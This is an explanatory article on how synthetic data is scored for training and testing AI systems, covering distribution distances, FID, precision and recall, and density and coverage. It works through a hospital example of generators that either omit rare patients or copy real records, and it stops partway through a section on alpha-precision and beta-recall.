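# When Synthetic Data Metrics Mislead About Training and Evaluating AI Systems

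## What synthetic data is for and how it is scored

Synthetic data is table records, images or text produced by a model or simulator, called the generator, rather than collected from the world. AI developers use it to train and test their systems, mostly where real data is scarce, private, or expensive or dangerous to collect. They usually judge its quality by a few scores, but data with serious faults can still score well. For example, it may leave out every rare case or include real people's records.

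The largest AI companies routinely train models on synthetic data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing under the EU's AI Act, reports that the company trained the model partly on synthetic text, images, video and audio, and lists its earlier models GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the generators. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text and images. Neither company says what share of the training data is synthetic.

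### Cases in tables, images and text

Banks cannot freely share their customers' transactions, which makes it hard to build software that spots money laundering. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), worked with the Alan Turing Institute and two companies to create a substitute for this data. According to the FCA's *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering*, they generated a fully synthetic dataset from real UK retail banking data, then added synthetic laundering scenarios of kinds seen in financial markets.

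For images, the driverless-car company Waymo (2026) describes a generator, the Waymo World Model, that produces driving scenes as camera pictures and lidar readings (lidar measures depth with laser light). The scenes include everyday traffic as well as events that a fleet of cars might never record, such as a tornado or a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

The largest volumes of synthetic data are text for language models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-weight language model trained on 17 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). The data company DatologyAI prepared the training text and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens in the process, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. It selected high-quality pages and turned them into question-and-answer pairs, gave them a more instructive tone,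 or reorganized them to make the information denser. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, an open corpus for training language models that is entirely synthetic, though its developers started from real documents, a collection of 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates methods that use real data directly from methods that do not, such as running a simulation or asking a general-purpose language model for a scientific article. (The paper uses the term "synthetic data" more broadly than is usual, and includes text by hired writers.) Most metrics compare synthetic data with a real sample, so a developer who works without real data may get poor quality and may also have no good way to find out. A developer who uses real data can make the comparison, but must also ask whether private details have passed from the real records into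 the synthetic ones.

### Training and testing

Synthetic training data seems to be much more useful as a supplement to real data than as a replacement for it. *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez, 2026) reviewed 160 studies of synthetic medical images. Models trained on synthetic images alone generally did worse than models trained on real ones. For segmentation, the task of outlining an organ or a tumour, the median change in the Dice coefficient (the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one) was −10.2%. Adding synthetic images to a real training set was associated with median gains of 1.2% in the Dice coefficient for segmentation and 4.3% in accuracy for classification. These medians pool very different studies, and the reviewers judged only 38% of the studies to have a low risk of bias, so the medians are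 better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

In testing, a developer runs a finished model on synthetic cases to infer how it will behave on real ones. Developers often use the same synthetic data for both training and testing. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls simulation "an essential tool for closed-loop training and testing" of its driving software. The FCA designed an event at which teams use its synthetic transactions to test detection techniques and also assess how well the data supports developing and validating detection systems.

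Faults in synthetic training data are easier to notice than faults in a synthetic test set. A test on real data will usually reveal poor training data, provided it includes the kinds of cases where that data hurt the model's performance. A fault in a synthetic test set directly affects the evaluation of the model, and there may be no later check before the model is in use.

### Fidelity, utility and privacy

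Most evaluations group their scores into three categories. Fidelity is how closely synthetic data resembles real data. Utility is how well it serves a stated task, usually training a model. Privacy concerns how much it reveals about the real records used to generate it.

*A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) illustrates fidelity, utility and privacy with a table of data from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care. Fidelity requires, among other things, that the synthetic haemoglobin values have the same distribution as the real ones. Utility requires that a model trained to recognize diabetes on synthetic records does about as well on real patients as a model trained on the same number of real records. Privacy fails if the synthetic table reproduces a rare combination of age, elective surgery and a leukaemia diagnosis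 that lets someone identify the real patient.

Stoian and colleagues add two more requirements. One is alignment with known facts, for example that a patient's minimum haemoglobin cannot exceed the maximum. The other is diversity, or coverage of the full variability of the real data. The three-heading scheme tends to include diversity under fidelity, which is unfortunate because each record in a table of "average" patients can look quite realistic even though the table as a whole lacks diversity.

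The main families of metrics are these:

- Distances between distributions put a number on the overall gap between real and synthetic data, either column by column or for all columns jointly. The standard one for images is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares features that a neural network extracts from the pictures.
- Precision and recall divide that gap into two parts. Precision is the share of synthetic records that lie where real records lie, and recall is the share of real records that fall within the range of the synthetic ones.
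- In a classifier two-sample test, the evaluator trains a classifier to separate real from synthetic records and reads accuracy near chance as similarity.
- Train on synthetic, test on real (TSTR) is the score on real data of a model trained only on synthetic data. Its baseline is the score of the same kind of model trained on real data (TRTR). Some evaluators also reverse the roles and test a model trained on real data against synthetic records (TRTS).
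- Distance to closest record (DCR) is how far a synthetic record lies from its nearest real training record. Membership inference is the attempt to work out, from a generator or its output, whether a given record was in the training data.

Distances, precision and recall, and the two-sample test are fidelity metrics. TSTR is a utility metric, and DCR and membership inference are privacy metrics.

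Evaluators pay more attention to fidelity and utility than to privacy. *Unraveling the Regimes of Synthetic Data Metrics* (Ravn, Galanos and colleagues, 2025) cites one review in which fidelity and utility made up over 80% of all recorded metrics. It cites another in which 95% of studies evaluated utility, but only 46% of those that offered synthetic data as a privacy measure evaluated privacy. Image evaluation is also uneven. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez found that 101 of the 160 medical studies assessed image quality automatically, while 50 included evidence from human readers.

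Neglecting privacy matters because privacy often falls when the other scores rise. Faul, Spycher and colleagues (2026) note in *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* that a more complex generator usually improves fidelity and utility but discloses more about the original records. In the extreme case, the generator reproduces its training data.

### The three datasets behind every score

A sound evaluation uses three sets of records. Before building the generator, the evaluator randomly splits the real data into training data for the generator and held-out data, which must not be used to build the generator or any model under test. The trained generator then produces the third set, the synthetic data.

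Fidelity metrics should compare synthetic data with held-out data, since both should resemble fresh draws from the same population. TSTR trains a model on the synthetic data and tests it on the held-out data. Privacy metrics also require the generator's training data. If synthetic records are much closer to the training records than held-out records are, the generator has probably copied training records.

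Evaluation needs real data held out from training, though evaluators may be tempted to skip this step because it leaves less data for the generator to learn from. If they measure fidelity against the training data instead, a generator that simply copies that data scores best. They also can't tell how close two independent samples of real data would be by chance, so a short distance between synthetic and training records could mean that the generator copied them or that the real records are close together anyway.

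The split can also leave rare groups out of the held-out data. Faul and colleagues worked with a table of 359 patients, a normal size in medical research. Holding back a fifth of such a table would give 72 patients to test on. If 1% of the population belonged to a rare group, the chance that none of those 72 patients did would be 0.99 to the power of 72, or about 48%. In that case, no metric that relies on the held-out data could detect that the group was missing from the synthetic data.

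The split between training and held-out data is hard to maintain with language models, because a generator trained on much of the public web may have been trained on the documents that an evaluator later treats as held-out.

### Four failures

Generators often fail to reproduce the tail of a distribution, which contains its uncommon groups, events and extreme values. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) found that synthetic survey respondents made some answers look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups. A pollster who relied on synthetic respondents would underestimate how many people hold the minority view.

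Generators can also memorize details of their training data and produce near-copies of real records, which is why Ponomareva and colleagues call it "a common and dangerous misconception" that synthetic data is inherently private. Their paper is about differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. Without this or a similar protection, there is no guarantee that synthetic data is private.

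Another failure appears only when developers train a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The text becomes less varied and less like real text at each step, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes. This decline is usually called model collapse, although authors define the term differently. A metric that compares one batch of synthetic data with one real sample measures a single step, so it may detect little of the decline.

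Finally, a weaker model can score above a stronger one on a synthetic test set, or a model that will fail in use can pass. This can happen even when each synthetic record is convincing, for instance if the set leaves out the cases on which the models differ.

### Two broken generators

Generators whose faults are known exactly make it easier to compare how well the metrics detect such failures. In this example, a hospital holds 20,000 records from a patient population in which 99% of records are common and 1% belong to a group with a rare disease. The hospital splits its records evenly into training data and held-out data, so each set has about 9,900 common records and 100 rare ones. Each generator produces 10,000 synthetic records.

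The omitting generator reproduces the common 99% perfectly and never produces the rare 1%. Its records are new, and each describes a believable common patient. The data is good enough for many purposes, such as checking that hospital software can load and display a patient table. For anything that concerns the rare disease, it is useless and can do harm. A diagnostic model trained only on this data would have no examples of the disease to learn from, and a model that misdiagnosed every patient with the disease could still get a perfect score on a test made from this data.

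The copying generator draws records at random from its training data, and may draw the same record more than once. Statisticians use this procedure, called the bootstrap, to estimate how uncertain a result is. About 100 of the generator's 10,000 output records will be of patients with the rare disease, the same share as in the training data. But every record belongs to a real patient. About 6,300 of the 10,000 training patients will appear at least once, including about 63 of the 100 with the rare disease, so publishing the output would publish their files. A model also can't learn anything from the output that isn't in the original table, and the output is a misleading test for any model already trained on that table.

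Real generators rarely have just one of these faults to this degree, and many have some of both. The following sections score the two example generators with each metric in turn.

### Better, and good enough

People use metrics to make both relative and absolute judgments about synthetic data. A developer choosing between generators needs to know which one is better, while a hospital deciding whether to release a synthetic table, or to train a diagnostic model on it, needs to know whether the data is good enough.

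The relative question is easier than the absolute one in one respect: a metric that overstates every generator's quality by the same amount still ranks them correctly, even though its absolute scores are wrong. But the highest-ranked generator can still be a bad one. The copying generator covers rare patients better than the omitting generator does, but protects privacy less well. Neither advantage makes a generator fit for a hospital that wants to publish data for research on the rare disease.

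Many metrics have no threshold for deciding whether synthetic data is good enough. A lower FID is better, for example, but no particular value marks the point at which synthetic scans become adequate for training a tumour detector. Real data can provide a partial reference point. An evaluator can score held-out real records as if a generator had produced them, to learn what score a fresh real sample would get. For utility, comparison with TRTR shows how much performance a model loses by training on synthetic records.

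How much loss is acceptable depends on the use, and no metric can determine it. Faul and colleagues argue that evaluators should fit their metrics to the purpose. They wanted to estimate women's cardiovascular risk when blood pressure and cholesterol readings were missing, so they judged utility by how well the synthetic records supported that prediction. A hospital that needs to recognize the rare disease would have to judge the synthetic data only on records of patients with that disease, and the generator that omits those patients produces no such records to score.

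## Distances between the real and the synthetic distribution

A distance between the real and synthetic distributions should be zero when they match and grow as they diverge. Evaluators can't compare the distributions directly, because even a large sample covers only a tiny part of the space of possible records. Instead, they reduce the data to a summary, such as the values in one column or the average of a neural network's features, and compare the summaries. Most problems with distances arise because very different datasets can share a summary.

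### One column at a time

The simplest summary is the distribution of a single column, called a marginal. For a column of categories, the usual metric is the total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

Here p(x) and q(x) are the shares of real and synthetic records in category x. The result runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for columns with no category in common. It equals the share of synthetic records that would have to change category for the shares to match.

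For a column of numbers, evaluators often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. If F(x) is the share of real values at or below x, and G(x) is the same share for synthetic values, the KS distance is the largest gap between them:

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|

These distances take little compute and catch real faults. *Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (Hudovernik, Jurkovič and Štrumbelj, 2024) compared six generators of multi-table databases, two of them commercial, and found that all six often failed to reproduce even single columns. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis Algorithms* (Du and Li, 2025) found the same weakness in CTGAN, a generator that many papers treat as a strong baseline.

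The omitting generator does very well on column distances. In the column that records whether a patient has the rare disease, 1% of real patients and 0% of synthetic patients have it, so the total variation distance is 0.01. The distance over the whole table is also 0.01, because the other 99% of the distribution matches perfectly. These distances are correct, but total variation weighs a lost group by its size, and the hospital cares about this group for reasons other than its size.

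An evaluator who looked at the disease column would notice that the 100 rare patients were missing, but the loss can be undetectable in a numerical column. Suppose the table has a blood marker that follows a standard normal distribution, N(0,1), in common patients and N(5,1) in rare ones. The KS distance between the real distribution and that of a generator that omits the rare patients is just under 0.01, while two independent real samples of 10,000 patients typically differ by about 0.012. Hudovernik and colleagues point out that reports of distances usually include no measure of uncertainty, so readers can't tell which differences are larger than chance would produce. They estimated the uncertainty by resampling the data 1,000 times.

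Column distances can also be zero when the data is badly wrong. For example, one column might record whether a patient had surgery and another whether the patient had a general anaesthetic. In the real data the two always agree, and half the patients have "yes" in both. A generator that fills each column with independent coin flips reproduces each column's distribution exactly, so both column distances are zero. But the real data has two combinations, each with a share of 0.5, while the synthetic data has four, each with a share of 0.25. The total variation distance over the pair is ½ × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, and half of the synthetic patients had either surgery without an anaesthetic or an anaesthetic without surgery.

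### Pairs of columns

Evaluators try to catch such faults by computing the correlation between each pair of columns in the real table and in the synthetic one, then averaging the absolute differences. In the surgery example, the correlation is 1 in the real data and 0 in the synthetic data, so the fault is obvious.

But correlation captures little of how two columns relate. Du and Li note that two columns can have the same correlation in the real and synthetic tables even when their distributions differ greatly. For example, if a generator doubles every blood pressure reading, none of the correlations change. Pairs of categorical columns and mixed pairs also need different statistics from pairs of numerical columns, which makes the results hard to combine.

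Comparing the full distribution of each pair of columns is better, but a similar failure can occur with three columns. Let two yes/no columns be independent coin flips, and let the third be "yes" exactly when the first two differ. A generator that makes all three columns independent coin flips reproduces the distribution of every pair perfectly, yet the total variation distance over the three columns is again 0.5. The same construction works for any number of columns.

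Comparing all columns at once would avoid this problem, but it takes far too much data. Twenty yes/no columns have 1,048,576 possible combinations. Unless a few combinations dominate, two samples of 10,000 records from the same distribution will share so few combinations that the total variation distance between the samples is close to 1.

Du and Li recommend the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of records moved times how far they move. It applies to numerical, categorical and mixed columns, and it reflects how far away the missing values are. For the blood marker from the generator that omits rare patients, the Wasserstein distance is 0.05, and it would be 0.5 if those patients had values around 50 instead of 5. The KS distance would be about 0.01 in both cases. If evaluators compute the Wasserstein distance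 on only one or two columns at a time, it still misses patterns that involve three.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records without counting combinations. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two records are. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is

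MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is an average, x and x′ are two real records, and y and y′ are two synthetic ones. If real and synthetic records follow the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel the converse also holds, so in principle MMD detects any difference at all, including both of the coin-flip examples. Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, list two more advantages: MMD assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions, and its standard estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average at any sample size.

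The evaluator must choose the bandwidth σ, which sets how close two records must be to count as similar. Small groups barely affect the result. If a generator omits a share ε of the population, MMD² equals ε² times the squared discrepancy between the omitted group and everyone else. With a Gaussian kernel, that squared discrepancy cannot exceed 2, so the omitting generator's MMD² is at most 0.0002. For the blood marker with a bandwidth of 1, it is about 0.0001, similar to the random variation between two real samples of 10,000.

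### Fréchet inception distance

Pixel-by-pixel comparison is of little use for images, since shifting a photograph slightly changes most of its pixels. FID compares features instead. The evaluator passes each image through Inception-v3, a neural network that learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, and takes 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer. For the real and synthetic sets separately, the evaluator then computes the mean μ of these features and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds each feature's variance and how each pair varies together. The distance is

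FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If both sets of features follow Gaussian (normal) distributions, this is exactly their squared Fréchet distance, another name for a squared Wasserstein distance.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where σ is now the standard deviation. For the blood marker, the real data has a mean of 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 and a variance of 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 × 5² = 1.2475, so its standard deviation is about 1.117. The omitting generator's synthetic data has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the squared Fréchet distance is 0.05² + 0.117², or about 0.016.

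A generator could instead reproduce every kind of patient, including rare ones, but add 0.127 to each marker value. This would harm hardly any uses of the data. Its squared Fréchet distance would be 0.127², which is also about 0.016, so the hospital can't tell from the score whether its data has a trivial offset or has lost every patient with the disease.

| Distance on the blood marker | Omitting generator | Harmless shift of 0.127 | Copying generator | Fresh real sample |
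|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| MMD², bandwidth 1 | 0.0001 | 0.003 | under 0.0001 | 0, give or take 0.0001 |
| Squared Fréchet | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.0009 | 0.0006 |

The first two results columns give exact distances between the distributions. The last two give typical results from comparing 10,000 records with 10,000 held-out ones. The harmless shift scores much worse than the loss of the rare patients on KS and MMD, and the copying generator scores nearly as well as new real data on all three metrics.

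The Fréchet distance best distinguishes the omission from chance here, but only because the group is far from the other patients and not too small. If the group made up 0.1% of patients instead of 1%, the score would fall to about 0.0002, below the roughly 0.0003 typical between two real samples of 10,000.

Swapping the real and synthetic sets does not change FID. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) points out that the score therefore can't distinguish a generator with too little variety from one with too much. Chen proposes an alternative that reports the direction of the difference separately.

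### Means and covariances are not enough

FID uses only means and covariances, so it is zero for any two distributions that share them. Jayasumana and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing points from a Gaussian distribution with points in four clusters. As they moved the clusters further apart while holding the overall mean and covariance fixed, the Fréchet distance stayed at 0.0 and MMD rose steadily. They also ran three statistical tests on the Inception features of 30,000 photographs, and all three firmly rejected the hypothesis that the features are Gaussian.

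Chen started from random noise and adjusted 512 images until their Inception means and covariances matched those of real photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 held-out real photographs. No ordinary generator would produce such images, and the real photographs scored badly partly because the sample was so small, but the experiment shows that a low FID does not prove realism. The kernel inception distance (KID), which applies MMD with a cubic kernel to the same features, has a similar weakness. Chen notes that it is zero whenever the two distributions agree on all moments up to the third.

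### Sample size

FID is also biased upwards in small samples. Errors in the estimated means and covariances add to the distance instead of cancelling out, and the covariance matrix alone has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues, 2026) measured the FID between random samples of real ImageNet photographs and the full training set of 1.2 million. It fell from 4.13 with 10,000 photographs to 1.37 with 30,000 and 0.85 with 50,000.

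Comparing generators at equal sample sizes doesn't entirely remove the bias, because it also depends on the generator. Borji (2021) reports in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* that earlier researchers showed this and proposed extrapolating the score to an infinite sample, a version called FID∞. Borji also reports that different image-resizing software can produce very different FIDs, so scores from separate papers may not be comparable.

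Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026) found in *M3-Score* that FID for brain scans varied by a factor of 2.52 across a twentyfold range of sample sizes. The usual remedy is to use about 50,000 images, but few medical researchers have that many.

### The feature network and human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of FID against human judgement. It covers 41 generators trained on four image collections: CIFAR10 (tiny pictures of objects), ImageNet, bedrooms and faces. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at images one at a time and judged whether each was real or generated, giving 207,000 responses. Each generator's score was its human error rate, the share of images that people judged wrongly.

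Outside CIFAR10, no common metric based on Inception features correlated strongly with the human error rate. Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in steps, produced the images that people most often mistook for real on three of the four collections, and they tied for first on faces. Yet FID often ranked them below generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator.

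Diversity did not explain the disagreement, although FID rewards it and people cannot judge it from one image at a time. Stein and colleagues tested this explanation with a separate measure of diversity within each ImageNet category. One GAN, GigaGAN, was further from the real data's diversity than most of the diffusion models but still had a better FID. The main cause seems to have been the Inception network. On photographs of faces, for example, the features that affected FID most were typically not part of the face.

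Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on a large and varied image collection without category labels, mostly restored the agreement with people. The choice of formula mattered much less, since with any given network the Fréchet distance, its extrapolated version and the kernel distance ranked the generators in almost the same order. Stein and colleagues conclude that the Fréchet distance is a strong metric if the network is good. However, a strong score may not mean that the generator has kept rare cases, because one generator still got a very strong DINOv2 score at a setting that made its images visibly less varied.

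Jayasumana and colleagues replaced both FID's network and its formula. Their metric, CMMD, applies MMD with a Gaussian kernel to features from CLIP, a network trained on 400 million captioned images. They tested it on a text-to-image model called Muse and a copy that they stopped early to make its images worse. Raters preferred the full model on 92.5% of 1,633 prompts and the early-stopped one on 6.9%. The early-stopped model had the better (lower) FID, at 18.42 against 21.40, but the full model had the better CMMD. The test shows that FID can rank two models in the wrong order, but with only one pair of models it can't show how often this happens.

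### Image metrics in 2025 and 2026

Later work supports the case against Inception features. *GICDM* (2026) reanalysed the 2023 human scores and found almost no significant correlation between them and any of the distance-based fidelity metrics it tested on Inception features. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) also finds that agreement with people depends strongly on the network. FID is still widely used, but some papers now report the newer metrics beside it. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026), for example, reports the DINOv2 distance and CMMD. However, one of the generators it tests works in a space built on DINOv2 features, so the DINOv2 distance is not an independent check on that generator.

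On ImageNet, FID no longer separates the best generators. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report an FID of 1.68 for ImageNet's real validation images, while many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower. They trained a generator directly to minimize FID and reached 0.72, although people can still tell generated images from real ones. Generators they trained on features from newer networks looked better but had worse FIDs. They propose averaging the distance over several networks and dividing by the result for real validation images. On a six-network version of this ratio, where real images score 1, their best generator scored 1.89.

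In the benchmark by Vashist and colleagues, training a generator called JiT-H to minimize FID lowered its FID from 1.65 to 0.39 but raised its DINOv2 distance from 80 to 124. The training also cut the generator from 99 steps per image to one, which would normally reduce quality somewhat, but the FID score did not reflect any loss. Vashist and colleagues consider the DINOv2 distance only somewhat more reliable than FID, because it also relies on means and covariances and gives a single number.

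No single network suits every kind of image. Nishankar and colleagues measured how well features from different networks separated real brain scans from generated ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Inception features scored 0.555, CLIP features 0.582, and features from a network trained on medical scans 0.819. CMMD wrongly rated CT scans as closer to real brain MRI than a weak MRI generator's output, while FID ordered the two correctly. Training on medical scans doesn't always help, though. They cite an earlier study in which networks trained on medical scans matched experts' rankings of generators less consistently than ImageNet networks did.

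### Gross damage and rankings

Distances are good at detecting large faults. According to Borji, FID responds to slight blur and small artifacts, and detects when a generator produces too little variety within a category. When Vashist and colleagues removed whole categories from a set of real ImageNet photographs, FID rose from 0.76 with all 1,000 categories to 7.80 with 500 and 35.46 with 100. Smaller distortions had much less effect. Doubling the share of a tenth of the categories, at the expense of the rest, raised FID only to 1.32, a smaller change than they got by sampling 10,000 real photographs instead of 30,000.

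Distances can also track progress during training, at least if the sample is large enough. *MIND* (Berthet, Wu et al., 2026) proposes replacing FID with an average of Wasserstein distances along random directions in feature space. This metric reliably separated real from generated images with 5,000 images, while FID needed more than 10,000. The paper also tested whether metrics could correctly rank levels of damage, such as increasing blur or replacing 1% to 10% of the images with face photographs. With 5,000 images or more, MMD and the new metric did equally well, and FID did worse on every kind of damage.

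Defenders of distances usually argue that developers mostly need a ranking, which a flawed score can still get right. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) adds that automated metrics give a reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical. This defence seems reasonable when the versions compared come from one generator, the reference images and sample size are the same, and the differences are large. It is weaker for small differences between different kinds of generator, such as the GANs and diffusion models that FID misranked.

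Even for a single generator, a metric's ranking of different settings can depend on the reference images. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) ran one text-to-image model with 15 to 50 steps per image. More steps generally gave better images, according to an automated quality score. As quality rose, FID improved when measured against two collections of faces but got worse against three collections with more variety, including ImageNet. Switching to KID or DINOv2 features did not remove the dependence on the reference set.

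On the varied collections, FID followed recall (how well the synthetic images cover the real ones) more closely than precision (how realistic the synthetic images are). Recall can fall while individual images improve, so FID was not necessarily wrong there. But a developer who saw only the FID would not know whether recall or precision had changed.

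## Precision, recall and the coverage of rare cases

Two generators can have almost the same FID and opposite faults. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) describes two GANs trained on handwritten digits, with FIDs of 32 and 29. One produced realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other produced poor digits that seemed to include all ten. The paper proposes splitting the distance into two scores, one for each fault.

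The definitions use the support of a distribution, meaning the set of records that it can produce:

precision = probability that a synthetic record lies in the support of the real distribution

recall = probability that a real record lies in the support of the synthetic distribution

The omitting generator has a precision of 1, because all its patients are realistic, and a recall of 0.99, because it can produce every kind of patient except the rare 1%. Like total variation, recall weights the lost group by its size, so it falls by only 0.01, and few developers would investigate a recall of 0.99.

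Supports also ignore proportions. A generator that produced the rare disease in one patient per million would have a recall of 1. To deal with this, Sajjadi and colleagues define a whole curve of precision and recall values:

precision(λ) = Σ min(λp(x), q(x))

recall(λ) = Σ min(p(x), q(x)/λ)

Here p(x) and q(x) are the real and synthetic shares of each kind of record, and λ runs over all positive numbers. Very large values of λ give the precision defined above, and very small ones give the recall. At λ = 1 both scores equal 1 minus the total variation distance, which is again 0.99 for the omitting generator. The curve is estimated by sorting the real and synthetic records together into 20 clusters and comparing their shares in each cluster. A group that makes up 1% of the records would often share a cluster with more common records, so its loss would be hard to see.

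Most evaluators now report two numbers, precision and recall, instead of a curve. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) shows that several of the usual pairs of scores estimate the end points of precision-recall curves.

### Nearest-neighbour precision and recall

The supports are unknown in practice, so evaluators estimate them from samples. The standard method comes from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2019). The evaluator converts every record to a list of numbers, which for images are features from a neural network. Around each real record, the evaluator then draws a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Together these balls approximate the real support, and precision is the share of synthetic records that fall inside at least one of them. For recall, the evaluator draws balls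 around the synthetic records in the same way and finds the share of real records that fall inside at least one. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use k = 3, with 50,000 real and 50,000 synthetic images.

Precision and recall revealed faults that FID did not. Among four versions of a face generator called StyleGAN, two had almost equally good FID, although practically all the images from one were broken and its precision was much lower. For BigGAN, a generator trained on ImageNet, recall was very low for categories such as lemons and broccoli, while FID was quite good. Pictures of lemons don't vary much, so a generator can miss most of the variation and still produce images close to the real ones in feature space.

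However, a perfect generator does not score 1. In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) drew two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian distribution and got a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67. If the hospital's table behaved like this, losing the rare patients would lower recall from 0.67 to about 0.66, a drop roughly as large as the random variation between samples of 10,000.

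Outliers are another problem, because an isolated record has a very large ball. Naeem and colleagues added distorted, atypical images to the output of StyleGAN, and recall rose by more than 11% for faces and 15% for bedrooms. In the hospital's case, one unrealistic synthetic patient might have a ball large enough to contain many of the real rare patients, and recall would count them all as covered.

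Recall also responds late when a generator gradually produces fewer samples from part of the data. In a test with ten groups, Naeem and colleagues increased the share of one group at the expense of the other nine. Recall did not respond until that group made up 90% of the synthetic data.

### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed two replacements that use only the balls around real records, since real data usually contains fewer outliers than synthetic data:

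density = average number of real balls that contain a synthetic record, divided by k

coverage = share of real records whose ball contains at least one synthetic record

Density is higher when synthetic records lie where real records are crowded, so the ball around a single outlier affects it less. Coverage fell steadily in the ten-group test.

For a perfect generator, the expected values of both scores are known whatever the data, and expected density is exactly 1. Coverage falls below 1 when some real records have no synthetic records in their balls. This happens to a real record only if its k nearest neighbours, among all the other records of both kinds, are all real. With equal numbers of real and synthetic records, each neighbour is equally likely to be either, so the chance of this is about 1/2 to the power of k. Naeem and colleagues recommend k = 5 with 10,000 records of each kind,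 which gives an expected coverage of 0.969.

The same argument gives expected scores for the two broken generators, if the rare patients lie well apart from the others:

| Score against held-out data | Omitting generator | Copying generator | Fresh real sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Coverage, k = 5 | 0.960 | 0.914 | 0.969 |
| Rare patients in 10,000 records | 0 | about 100 | about 100 |

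The copying generator has a lower coverage score than the omitting one. Its output includes rare patients but contains only about 6,300 distinct records, so it leaves more balls empty. The omitting generator's 0.960 is probably further below 0.969 than chance would explain, so a careful evaluator might notice that something was wrong. But a perfect generator would also score 0.960 if it delivered about 9,000 records instead of 10,000.

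Outliers can still badly distort density. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) reports a density of 2.47 for a weak generator of CIFAR10 images. The balls around four odd real photographs, including a camouflaged cat and a horse that seemed to have two legs, were so large that each contained more than 10,000 of the 50,000 synthetic images. Limiting every ball's radius to the median reduced the density to 0.00.

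Their own versions of the two scores limit how much any one record can contribute and rescale the results so that 0.9 means "as good as a mixture of 90% real records and 10% junk". On this scale the omitting generator's coverage is about 0.99, which is easy to interpret but gives no more warning of the omission than before. The best CIFAR10 generators score only about 0.4. Their output seems unlikely to be as bad as a collection in which 60% of the images are noise, so the scale may be less literal than it looks. The scores worked better for ranking generators, correlating above 0.8 with human judgements on three of the four image collections that Stein and colleagues had used.

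### Alpha-precision and beta-recall

Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, took a different approach to outliers. They define the α-support of a distribution as the smallest region that holds a share α of its records. With α = 0.9, for example, it contains the most typical 90%. The scores are:

P_α = share of synthetic records in the α-support of the real data

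R_β = share of real records in the β-support of the synthetic data

If the two distributions match, then P_α = α and R_β = β at every level. The integrated scores summarize how far the curves depart from this:

integrated α-precision = 1 − 2 ∫ |P_α − α| dα

integrated β-recall = 1 − 2 ∫ |R_β − β| dβ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and both scores equal 1 when the distributions match. Unlike ordinary precision and recall, they take account of proportions as well as supports. (Alaa and colleagues also published a third score, authenticity, which concerns copying.)

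For the generator that omits rare patients, R_β is 0.99β, because the region that holds a share β of the synthetic patients also holds a share β of the common real patients but no rare ones. The average gap is then 0.005, so integrated β-recall is 0.99. Integrated α-precision is also 0.99 if the rare patients occupy the sparsest part of the real distribution.

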